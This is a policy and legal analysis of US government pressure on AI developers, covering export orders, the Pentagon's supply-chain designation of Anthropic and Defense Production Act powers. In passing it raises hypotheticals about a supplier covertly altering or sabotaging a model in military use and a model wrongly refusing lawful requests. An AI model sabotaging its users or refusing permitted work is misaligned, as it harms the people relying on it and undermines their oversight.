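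Officials can set conditions that have nothing to do with the danger. Suppose the fix they originally wanted costs $30 million. They could also demand $100 million of free computing power, and the company in the first row would still accept, because $130 million is less than $200 million. American land law has a rule against this. In Nollan v. California Coastal Commission (1987), California would let a couple replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court held that a condition on a permit must serve the same purpose as refusing the permit would. In Dolan v. City of Tigard (1994), it added that the condition must be roughly proportionate to the harm the project would cause.

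Those cases protect landowners, and a court might well decline to extend them to export licences, but they are still a good way to sort Anthropic's concessions. The new classifier directly addresses the weakness that led to the order. Early access to future models is less closely connected to that weakness, and the staff and computing power for the government's priorities are the least connected, unless they go mainly to testing safeguards. That does not make them improper, since Anthropic may have offered them gladly, but a veto with no deadline can produce concessions of this kind.

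The government also stands to lose from a ban, which improves the company's bargaining position. A long ban on a leading American model could damage confidence in the whole industry, and it keeps the model from people who would use it to repair software. Rozenshtein noted that both sides signalled within days that they wanted a quick settlement. A company with only one good model and little cash would have had to settle on worse terms than Anthropic did.

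### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

Critics have called the new system licensing in practice. The title of Conner's article refers to a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used nearly the same phrase to Semafor and predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, which an official can grant or refuse, and faces a penalty if it acts without it. These conditions applied by law to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between 12 and 30 June.

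The opposing view is that the companies still chose how to respond. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Anthropic itself "concluded that compliance meant shutting the models down for everyone". OpenAI could have declined a request that no law backed. The White House maintains that nobody needs its permission.

This view is only partly right about Anthropic. On the evening of 12 June, the company had little choice, because the alternative to a total shutdown was to risk criminal penalties. TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued* quotes Legion's complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and complied under threat. Anthropic had more freedom over the following weeks. It might have built a nationality check and brought the models back for Americans, or sued, as it had over the Pentagon's supply-chain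 risk designation. It chose to negotiate, and it got both models back faster than it would have through most lawsuits.

OpenAI's case is harder to classify because it depends on what happens to a company that refuses. If Sacks is right, there is one precedent, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model, Anthropic refused, and a binding order followed. Kessler's remark in July makes a repeat more credible. A sensible lawyer would now tell a developer that skipping the voluntary review is legal but risky.

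However, Anthropic had not avoided review before it received the June order. It had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and the order was over a weakness that Amazon found afterwards. The precedent is therefore about refusing a specific fix, and it does not show what would happen to a developer that stayed out of the framework and had no known flaw in its model.

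The arrangement is also worse for companies than ordinary licensing, as Anthropic's experience shows. A licence normally protects its holder. A drug company, for example, knows what it had to prove to get a medicine approved, and the regulator needs grounds and a procedure to withdraw the approval. Anthropic cooperated before the launch, but this gave it no protection. This may be why the company has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, also objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. In response to calls for clearer rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

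The term "de facto licensing" is therefore accurate for Anthropic's two models in June and a reasonable worry for other developers' models. It would be accurate for the whole industry if BIS sent a developer a letter simply for releasing a model without review.

### Requests backed by threats

American courts have long dealt with officials who get what they want from private companies by asking. Courts in these cases consider whether a company's decision was really the government's, because the Constitution restrains governments but mostly not companies. They also consider whether the official persuaded the company or coerced it.

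In Blum v. Yaretsky (1982), the Supreme Court considered when a private party's decision counts as the state's. New York paid for the care of poor patients in private nursing homes. Committees of doctors at the homes decided that some patients no longer needed such intensive care, and the state then adjusted their benefits. The patients claimed that the state had violated their right to a fair procedure. The Court ruled against them, although the state regulated the homes closely and paid most of the bills. A private decision counts as the state's only if officials used coercive power or gave so much encouragement, openly or covertly, that "the choice must in law be deemed to be that of the State". Approving or going along with a private party's decision is not enough. The doctors had used their own medical judgement, and the state had not set the standards they applied.

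In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Court considered a claim that Maria Vullo, New York's chief regulator of insurers and banks, had coerced companies into cutting ties with the NRA, a gun rights group. The NRA alleged that she had told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters encouraging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the NRA. The Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize and try to persuade, but they may not say or do anything that, in context, a reasonable listener would take as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress somebody's speech.

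The Court distinguished the two by considering the official's choice of words and tone, whether she had regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of books it found objectionable, and police officers followed up. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the Court still found its advice coercive.

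### The tests applied to GPT-5.6

In June, OpenAI decided to begin with a limited release, and someone chose which customers would be included. A court might attribute these decisions to the government.

Based on the facts made public so far, the limited release was probably OpenAI's own choice under Blum. Officials encouraged it by asking for it, but OpenAI weighed the request against its commercial interests and explained why it agreed. AI companies also stagger releases without official pressure, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

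A court could reach a different conclusion about the choice of customers. Suppose that a security company wanted GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI was willing to sell, and an official struck the company off the list. If access needed approval "customer by customer", as Altman told his staff, the company would have a good argument that the state made the decision to exclude it. If OpenAI picked the partners and only sent the government their names, as its public statement suggests, the decision resembles those of the nursing home doctors. A court would need to know whether officials rejected anybody, and what OpenAI would have done if it disagreed.

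The factors from Vullo point in different directions:

- The White House offices that made the request cannot license models. Lutnick can, and he spoke to Altman two days before the preview began. After Bantam Books, the offices' lack of formal power would not settle the matter in any case.
- No transcript or letter is public, so the tone is unknown. OpenAI described what it received as a request.
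- Nobody has reported that an official mentioned export controls or any other consequence to OpenAI. But Lutnick had issued the order against Anthropic only 12 days before he spoke to Altman, and Altman could hardly have forgotten it.
- Altman said that agreeing was the best way to a wide release. This could mean that he expected a block if he refused, or just that he expected cooperation to make the testing go faster.

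Kessler's warning came after OpenAI announced the full launch, so it cannot have influenced the company's decision in June. It could matter a great deal to a developer that receives a request now. Axios's source also denied that the administration was suddenly becoming stricter, and said that models of this calibre now get such treatment.

A claim under Vullo would also be difficult because Vullo protects speech. Officials wanted to limit GPT-5.6 because of what it could do to computer systems, and there is no sign that they objected to any opinion. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech and that the government meant to suppress that speech. Such lawsuits will probably be rare, because a company in OpenAI's position would have to accuse officials whose cooperation it needs for its next release.

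The most useful missing evidence is a record of what Lutnick told Altman on 24 June and the list of proposed partners, including any names officials removed. Protect Democracy is suing for the framework and its legal basis, so it might not get those records even if it wins completely.

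## Contract: the government as customer

A government that buys from an AI company can influence it without passing a law or opening an investigation, because the company wants the business. The company can normally turn the business down, but when Anthropic refused new contract terms in February 2026, the Pentagon responded with measures that no private customer could have taken.

### What a customer can enforce

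A contract binds both sides to the terms they agreed to. If the supplier breaks them, the customer can claim damages, usually enough to leave it as well off as if the supplier had complied. The customer can also end the contract after a serious breach, or decline to renew it when it expires.

Suppose a ministry hires an AI company for two years to summarize medical records. If the service fails for a week, the ministry can recover the cost of temporary staff. If the ministry wants one of the model's safeguards removed partway through the contract, it has to negotiate, and the company may refuse and continue under the original terms. The US government's standard terms for commercial products and services also allow changes only by written agreement.

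Most federal contracts also let the government end them when that suits it, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. This right, called termination for convenience, is one that private customers rarely have. The supplier recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but no profit on the rest.

Suppose a supplier has an $11 million contract that it expects to cost $10 million to perform, and the customer cancels after the supplier has spent $4 million. A private customer in breach would owe about $5 million, because the supplier could claim its whole expected profit. The government would owe about $4.4 million, plus the cost of winding up the work. In G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States (1963), the Court of Claims read the government's right to cancel on these terms into an Army housing contract that did not mention it.

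The Constitution limits the government's right to end a contract. In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), a trash hauler claimed that a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticized the county. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, though judges must weigh the government's interests as a customer against the contractor's right to speak.

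### The terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin describes the relationship in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

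The terms for the military's use of Claude always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025, Pentagon officials planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording, "any lawful use".

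Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that lawmakers had not written existing laws with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records on millions of people, then use a model to profile each of them.

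The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides what the military does within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also objected on practical grounds. He said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to wait for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in approving operations beyond the limits themselves.

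On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He also told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another company's models.

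An ordinary customer would have accepted that offer. When Anthropic declined the new term the Pentagon had asked for, the Pentagon could have ended the agreement and bought from another supplier.

### The announced ban and the statutes

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted on X that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

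The formal paperwork came the following week and was much narrower. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made two designations, each under a different statute.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
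| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems and the technology it buys for them | Exclude the supplier from its contracts, and from subcontracts for work done for it |
| Court that reviews it | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2-1, 25 September |

Neither statute lets the Pentagon forbid a contractor's unrelated dealings with Anthropic, and government lawyers conceded that Hegseth's broader ban had no statutory basis. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they also told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the section 3252 designation, contractors could also use Claude as a general tool to write software for a national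 security system.

But Hegseth never withdrew his post. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon has wide discretion in choosing contractors, so it could enforce an illegal ban by quietly giving the next contract to another company. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival's model on a Food and Drug Administration project unrelated to defence.

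According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Pentagon invoked the rarely used section 4713 instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, which would have been gentler.

### The California ruling on retaliation

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August.

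To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

There was unusually direct evidence of the motive for the designation. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in the contract for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

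Government lawyers replied that Anthropic's refusal of the terms would have led to the same result even if the company had kept quiet. Lin thought this was undermined by their own argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever contract it had signed. By that reasoning, accepting the terms in February would not have prevented the result either.

She also considered the more lenient Umbehr test, which applies when the government acts as a customer. She decided it did not apply here, because banning a company from all federal work and telling other businesses to shun it are uses of sovereign power, not contractual power. In her view, Anthropic would have won under that test too.

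Lin also read section 3252 as covering an adversary's hidden acts, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. She found that Hegseth never explained which less intrusive measures he had considered. She also found that the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Finally, she found that the government violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to answer the accusations before the measures took effect.

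Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no power at all to give the order to federal agencies. Lin's ruling protects the company from punishment, but the Pentagon can still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The appeals court's 2-1 ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been unsympathetic to Anthropic from early on. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

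Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a recent dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in the operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

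The majority held that section 4713 requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It treated any failure to give earlier notice as harmless, because Anthropic had since presented its case and Hegseth had rejected it. It did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

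The courts disagreed about why the government acted. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. Lin had focused on different speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's position in the negotiations. Officials may have punished Anthropic for that criticism even if nobody punished it for its views on regulation. Michael's memorandum makes that possibility hard to dismiss, whichever statute is at issue.

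In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage", so it should mean something subversive and deceptive. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress itself described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors more uncertain.

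Henderson's concern about the consequences is persuasive. Read literally, the majority's definition could cover any software company that removes a feature in an update. The statute also requires that an exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available, but these conditions restrain officials very little if a court accepts that a clean break satisfies both.

In its October petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions, including Lin's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse predicts a rehearing because the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

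### Is a supplier that can change its model a security risk?

The government changed its argument during the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users ask it. The government produced no evidence to the contrary and later wrote that access to installed models was not its true concern.

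The government's lawyers then focused on new versions of the model, arguing that Anthropic might train them to behave differently without telling anyone. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version before use and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. The D.C. Circuit's majority found these safeguards insufficient because the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and must eventually accept new versions trained by Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

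Some of the government's concern is justified. No set of tests can cover everything soldiers might ask of a model. A model Anthropic had trained to respect privacy might misclassify a lawful search of intercepted messages as mass surveillance and refuse to help. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the designation on similar grounds, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

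But the argument applies to every company that trains models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The main difference between Anthropic and its competitors was that Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it would not allow. A company that planned to sabotage its customer would have had good reason to sign the new terms and keep quiet.

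If the Pentagon cannot rely on a supplier, the obvious remedy is to stop buying from it. But the supplier's products could still reach the Pentagon through other contractors. A company that supplies targeting software, for example, might build Claude into it without the Pentagon's knowledge. This risk is the best argument for a power to exclude a supplier from other companies' military work. It does not support a ban on unrelated business, and a clause in the Pentagon's own contracts might have solved the problem with less harm to Anthropic.

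### Three ways to use buying power

A government can refuse to buy from a supplier, stop other companies from doing business with it, or demand that it change the product it sells to everyone. People on both sides of the dispute have tended to treat these three acts as one. The table applies the five questions about government powers to each act.

| | Refusing to buy | Excluding the supplier from others' business | Demanding a change to the product for everyone |
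| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit or command? | Limit, and a mild one | Limit, but it can pressure the supplier to give in | Command |
| Matters covered | The government's own purchases | Military work under the statutes, all commerce under Hegseth's post | One feature, for every customer |
| Rule for all? | Need not be, since buyers choose between suppliers | No, one company | Depends on whether rivals face the same demand |
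| Refusal and review | Costs the contract, with limited review | Also costs other customers, and review may take months | Depends on the threat behind the demand |
| Managers | No say | No say | No say |

Refusing to buy is the weakest of the three, but a government can still use it to regulate. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. In Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould (1986), the Supreme Court held that the state was trying to enforce labour law rather than simply making purchases, and struck the rule down because federal law already covered the subject. The case concerns states' powers and would not bind the Pentagon, but its reasoning helps distinguish purchasing from regulation. A buyer is choosing a product if it rejects a model that might refuse orders, but is regulating speech if its reason is that the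 developer gave a critical interview.

By this standard, Hegseth's January policy was a legitimate use of buying power. It applied to every AI supplier and concerned how the military would use what it bought. A developer that disliked it could sell to other customers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

Exclusion gives the government far more leverage because it takes away customers who were satisfied with the product. Its effects can also extend beyond its legal scope. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude in twenty projects, one of them for the Pentagon, may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove it has kept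 the Pentagon project separate.

The Pentagon wanted different terms for the military and its contractors, not a change to what Anthropic sells everyone. Anthropic could have accepted those terms and kept both restrictions for other customers. The blocking system that Anthropic added to Fable in June is a better example of a change for everyone, but officials obtained it through an export order, not a contract.

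A large buyer can also change a whole market without making such a demand. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power. Many manufacturers found it simplest to make all their computers meet the standard, so private customers got them too. Manufacturers could have ignored the standard if they were willing to lose federal sales.

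None of these acts let officials choose Anthropic's managers or decide later questions for the company. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for a core decision about which uses to refuse, but did not manage to replace that decision with its own. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, its leaders and most of its customers.

### When one customer's preference becomes an order

The Pentagon might have succeeded in pressuring a company that depended on it more. The national accounts standard mainly addresses companies that sell only to public bodies, so it offers little guidance on companies that make a smaller share of their sales to government.

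No single share of revenue marks the boundary, because it depends on how much private revenue the company would lose by complying. Suppose the government threatens to stop buying unless a company changes its product in a way that would drive away some private customers. If every customer is equally profitable, the company does better by giving in once the government's share of revenue exceeds c ÷ (1 + c), where c is the fraction of private revenue that the change would cost.

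| Private revenue lost by making the change | Government share at which giving in pays |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | About 5% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | About 33% |
| All of it | 50% |

A government that buys 5% of a company's output can therefore obtain a change that hardly bothers anyone else, but it has to buy more than half to force a change that would ruin the company's sales to private customers.

A power to exclude the company from other business lowers these thresholds. Suppose the government accounts for only 2% of revenue. The threat to stop buying would, by itself, make the company accept a change that cost it up to about 2% of its private revenue. If the government could also scare away a tenth of the private business, the company would accept a change that cost it up to about 12%, roughly six times as much.

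Anthropic's estimates fit this pattern. The company told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the full restrictions would, by its estimate, cost Anthropic at least 20 times as much as losing that agreement. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high. The government pointed out that the company's revenue grew in the spring, but by then Lin had suspended the measures before her.

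A customer's share of revenue also understates the pressure it can put on a company with large fixed commitments. If a developer earns $100 million and owes $95 million for computing power, losing a customer worth 6% of revenue turns its profit into a loss. Anthropic's computing commitments leave it more exposed to losing such a customer than its long list of private customers suggests.

American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, treating the whole federal government as one customer. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, investors will learn if its federal business reaches that level. Reaching it would be a sign that the company depends on the government for revenue, but little evidence of who makes the company's decisions.

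Even a company that makes most of its sales to the government can have some freedom to refuse work. The American arms maker Northrop Grumman made more than 80% of its sales to the US government in 2017. That year it withdrew from competitions to build a training jet for the Air Force and a refuelling drone for the Navy. It could forgo either contract because it had many others from the same customer, but it could not have given up all of them and survived in its existing form.

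## Compelled production under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the US president take away part of a company's control over what it makes, including its freedom to turn down orders, while its owners, board and managers stay in place. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 but never issued an order under it.

### Whether the act is still in force

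Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* reports that a defence law of December 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. On 2 September, President Trump signed a stopgap budget law that, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), funds agencies through 11 December and extends "authorities for a broad range of programs". The notice does not name the DPA, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from 2 August, would move the act's expiry to 11 December.

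Federal officials also kept using the act after September, announcing $42 million on 19 October for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The act is therefore almost certainly in force with its powers unchanged, and most of it will lapse on 11 December unless Congress acts again.

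The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a larger pending rewrite, H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to September 2031 and narrow Title I, the part on compulsory orders. The president can now give defence orders priority whenever he "deems" it necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill he would also need a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41-0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. The new condition might restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and keep dozens in force at once.

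### Four powers in one statute

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis published the day after Hegseth's threat, distinguishes between several powers covered by the phrase "invoking the DPA."

| Power | What officials could require of an AI developer | Past use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting information (Title VII) | Reports on training, safety tests and model weights | President Biden used it on AI companies, in an order since rescinded |
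| Putting defence orders first (Title I) | Service to the Pentagon ahead of other customers | Routine, including for software |
| Compelling acceptance of contracts (Title I) | Work the company would rather refuse | Legal limits largely untested |
| Allocating goods and services (Title I) | Part of its capacity for chosen users, on set conditions | Rationing of aluminium and copper in the Korean War, rare since |

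Reporting requirements leave every core decision with the company, though Republicans called even Biden's reporting rule overreach. A priority order requires the company to serve the government ahead of other customers. Suppose a developer's servers can answer a million requests an hour and customers use all of that capacity. If the Pentagon places a priority order for 200,000 requests an hour, the developer must fill the whole order and divide the remaining 800,000 among its other customers. The Pentagon pays for the order and gets the same product as they do.

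Compelled acceptance goes further because it can force a company into a contract it doesn't want. In March 2020, President Trump used the act to order General Motors to accept federal contracts for ventilators. GM was already preparing to build ventilators with a medical company, so no court had to decide whether the order was lawful.

In the 1960s, the government used the DPA to compel chemical companies to produce Agent Orange, a herbicide for the Vietnam War, and dictated the formula. Veterans later sued the companies over illnesses, and the companies settled. In Hercules v. United States (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two of the companies. The act gives a company a defence against claims over what it did to comply with an order, but if that defence fails, the government does not have to pay for the harm, even though it compelled the production.

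The allocation power is the broadest on paper, covering "materials, services, and facilities" and letting the president attach whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used it since the Korean War. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Advanced chips could pass that test more easily than a model, which a company can copy at almost no cost.

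Wilfully refusing an order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but an executive would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. If the company still refuses, officials cannot use the act to take it over. The act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

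### What Hegseth was threatening

Hegseth never published the order he had in mind. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, and most likely wanted Claude without the contract's two limits. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, instead describe an attempt to make a company "redesign the safety architecture of its product". They say the threat is probably the most expansive act of AI regulation the US government has attempted. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported that the aim was to make Anthropic give up its "guardrails", a word that covers both contract terms and trained behaviour. Lee and colleagues' description fits an order to retrain Claude, but overstates one that would only have removed two clauses from the contract.

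Democrats objected to both uses. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren says that Congress did not pass the act to give officials "tools to extort American companies". She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using it against such companies would destroy its bipartisan support. The warning is also a practical threat, because the president needs Congress to keep renewing the act.

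Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea of a DPA order. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that such an order fitted badly with a supply-chain risk designation, because it treats a product as essential to defence while the designation treats the product's supplier as a danger. Even if officials sincerely believed that Claude was valuable and Anthropic unreliable, they would have had trouble defending an order to supply the model alongside a ban on buying it.

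Baker observed that officials sometimes get what they want through consultation, without issuing an order, because everyone knows the power exists. In this case the threat failed because Amodei refused. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock expected that if the government had issued an order, Anthropic would have complied under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately asked a court to block the order temporarily. Courts can sometimes do this within days.

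### Earlier access to an existing model

The government's case is strongest when the president uses the priority power only to have government orders for an existing product filled first. The product stays the same, and the company loses only the freedom to serve other customers sooner. A developer already selling a model would have few grounds to object. Anthropic did not contest this power and had been supplying the Pentagon willingly.

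The government has a weaker case for demanding a model that is not yet for sale. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it makes only for its own use and has not supplied to anyone in the past two years. A developer that keeps its strongest model for in-house research could rely on that rule. Its argument would be much weaker for a model like Mythos in April, when Anthropic had already given it to selected outside organizations.

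However, the right to reject orders applies "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could remove this protection for a particular order. The company would then have to argue that the statute itself does not authorize such an order.

### The same model without usage restrictions

If the Pentagon ordered Claude on its own terms, with no ban on any lawful use, government lawyers would say that the product is identical because the weights and abilities are the same and only the contract differs. Anthropic's lawyers would say that the limits are part of the service and that the company doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. A car rental firm that forbids racing could similarly argue that it has never offered rentals for racing, even though the car would be the same.

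One of the government's two routes is the priority power, but another of the Commerce Department's exceptions lets a supplier turn away a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic had included the two limits in its terms for military use from the start, so they were about as regularly established as a young company's terms can be. The Commerce Department would have to override the exception.

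The allocation power avoids that problem, because the president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of this wording arguably favours the government, though Bullock thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Dropping two contractual limits would not have changed the model's weights, which also helps the government's case.

The history of the allocation power favors Anthropic. During the Korean War, officials used it to decide who got how much copper. Using it to remove a supplier's terms of sale is different, and courts have hardly examined that use. Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear language from Congress before they find a vast power in a vague statute. That argument would be harder to make because Congress plainly meant the DPA to compel companies to do some things against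 their will.

### A retrained model without its safeguards

Claude refuses some requests because of its training, so removing a contract clause would not stop those refusals. Anthropic's staff would have to collect requests that Claude refuses, train it to comply with them, and then check that the training had not damaged its other abilities or made it help people it shouldn't.

The government could argue that retraining is a service under the act, which defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. Federal emergency and homeland security officials have also long held that the act lets the government require companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply, and the ventilator order was based on that view.

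Anthropic would answer that a retrained Claude is a new product. Baker argues that if Congress had wanted to force companies to supply new products, that "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it isn't. The regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein takes the general view that a demand is harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products, and the demand for a retrained Claude goes the furthest.

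The company could also object on First Amendment grounds. If choosing how a model should answer is an editorial decision, then an order to remove the model's limits on surveillance and weapons forces the company to express values it rejects. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes. Government lawyers could reply that a model for soldiers is a tool, like a missile's guidance software, which nobody regards as its maker's opinion. That reply is good for a version that only the military uses, but it would be weak if officials ordered the same change to the version the public uses.

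Enforcement would be difficult even if the government won. A court can easily check whether a mill delivered 500 tons of steel, but it would struggle to tell whether engineers had tried hard to remove a refusal or had stopped at the first version that passed the Pentagon's tests. The engineers could also resign. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an order to retrain gives officials formal authority over work that only the company's staff understand well enough to do.

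### The iPhone cases of 2016

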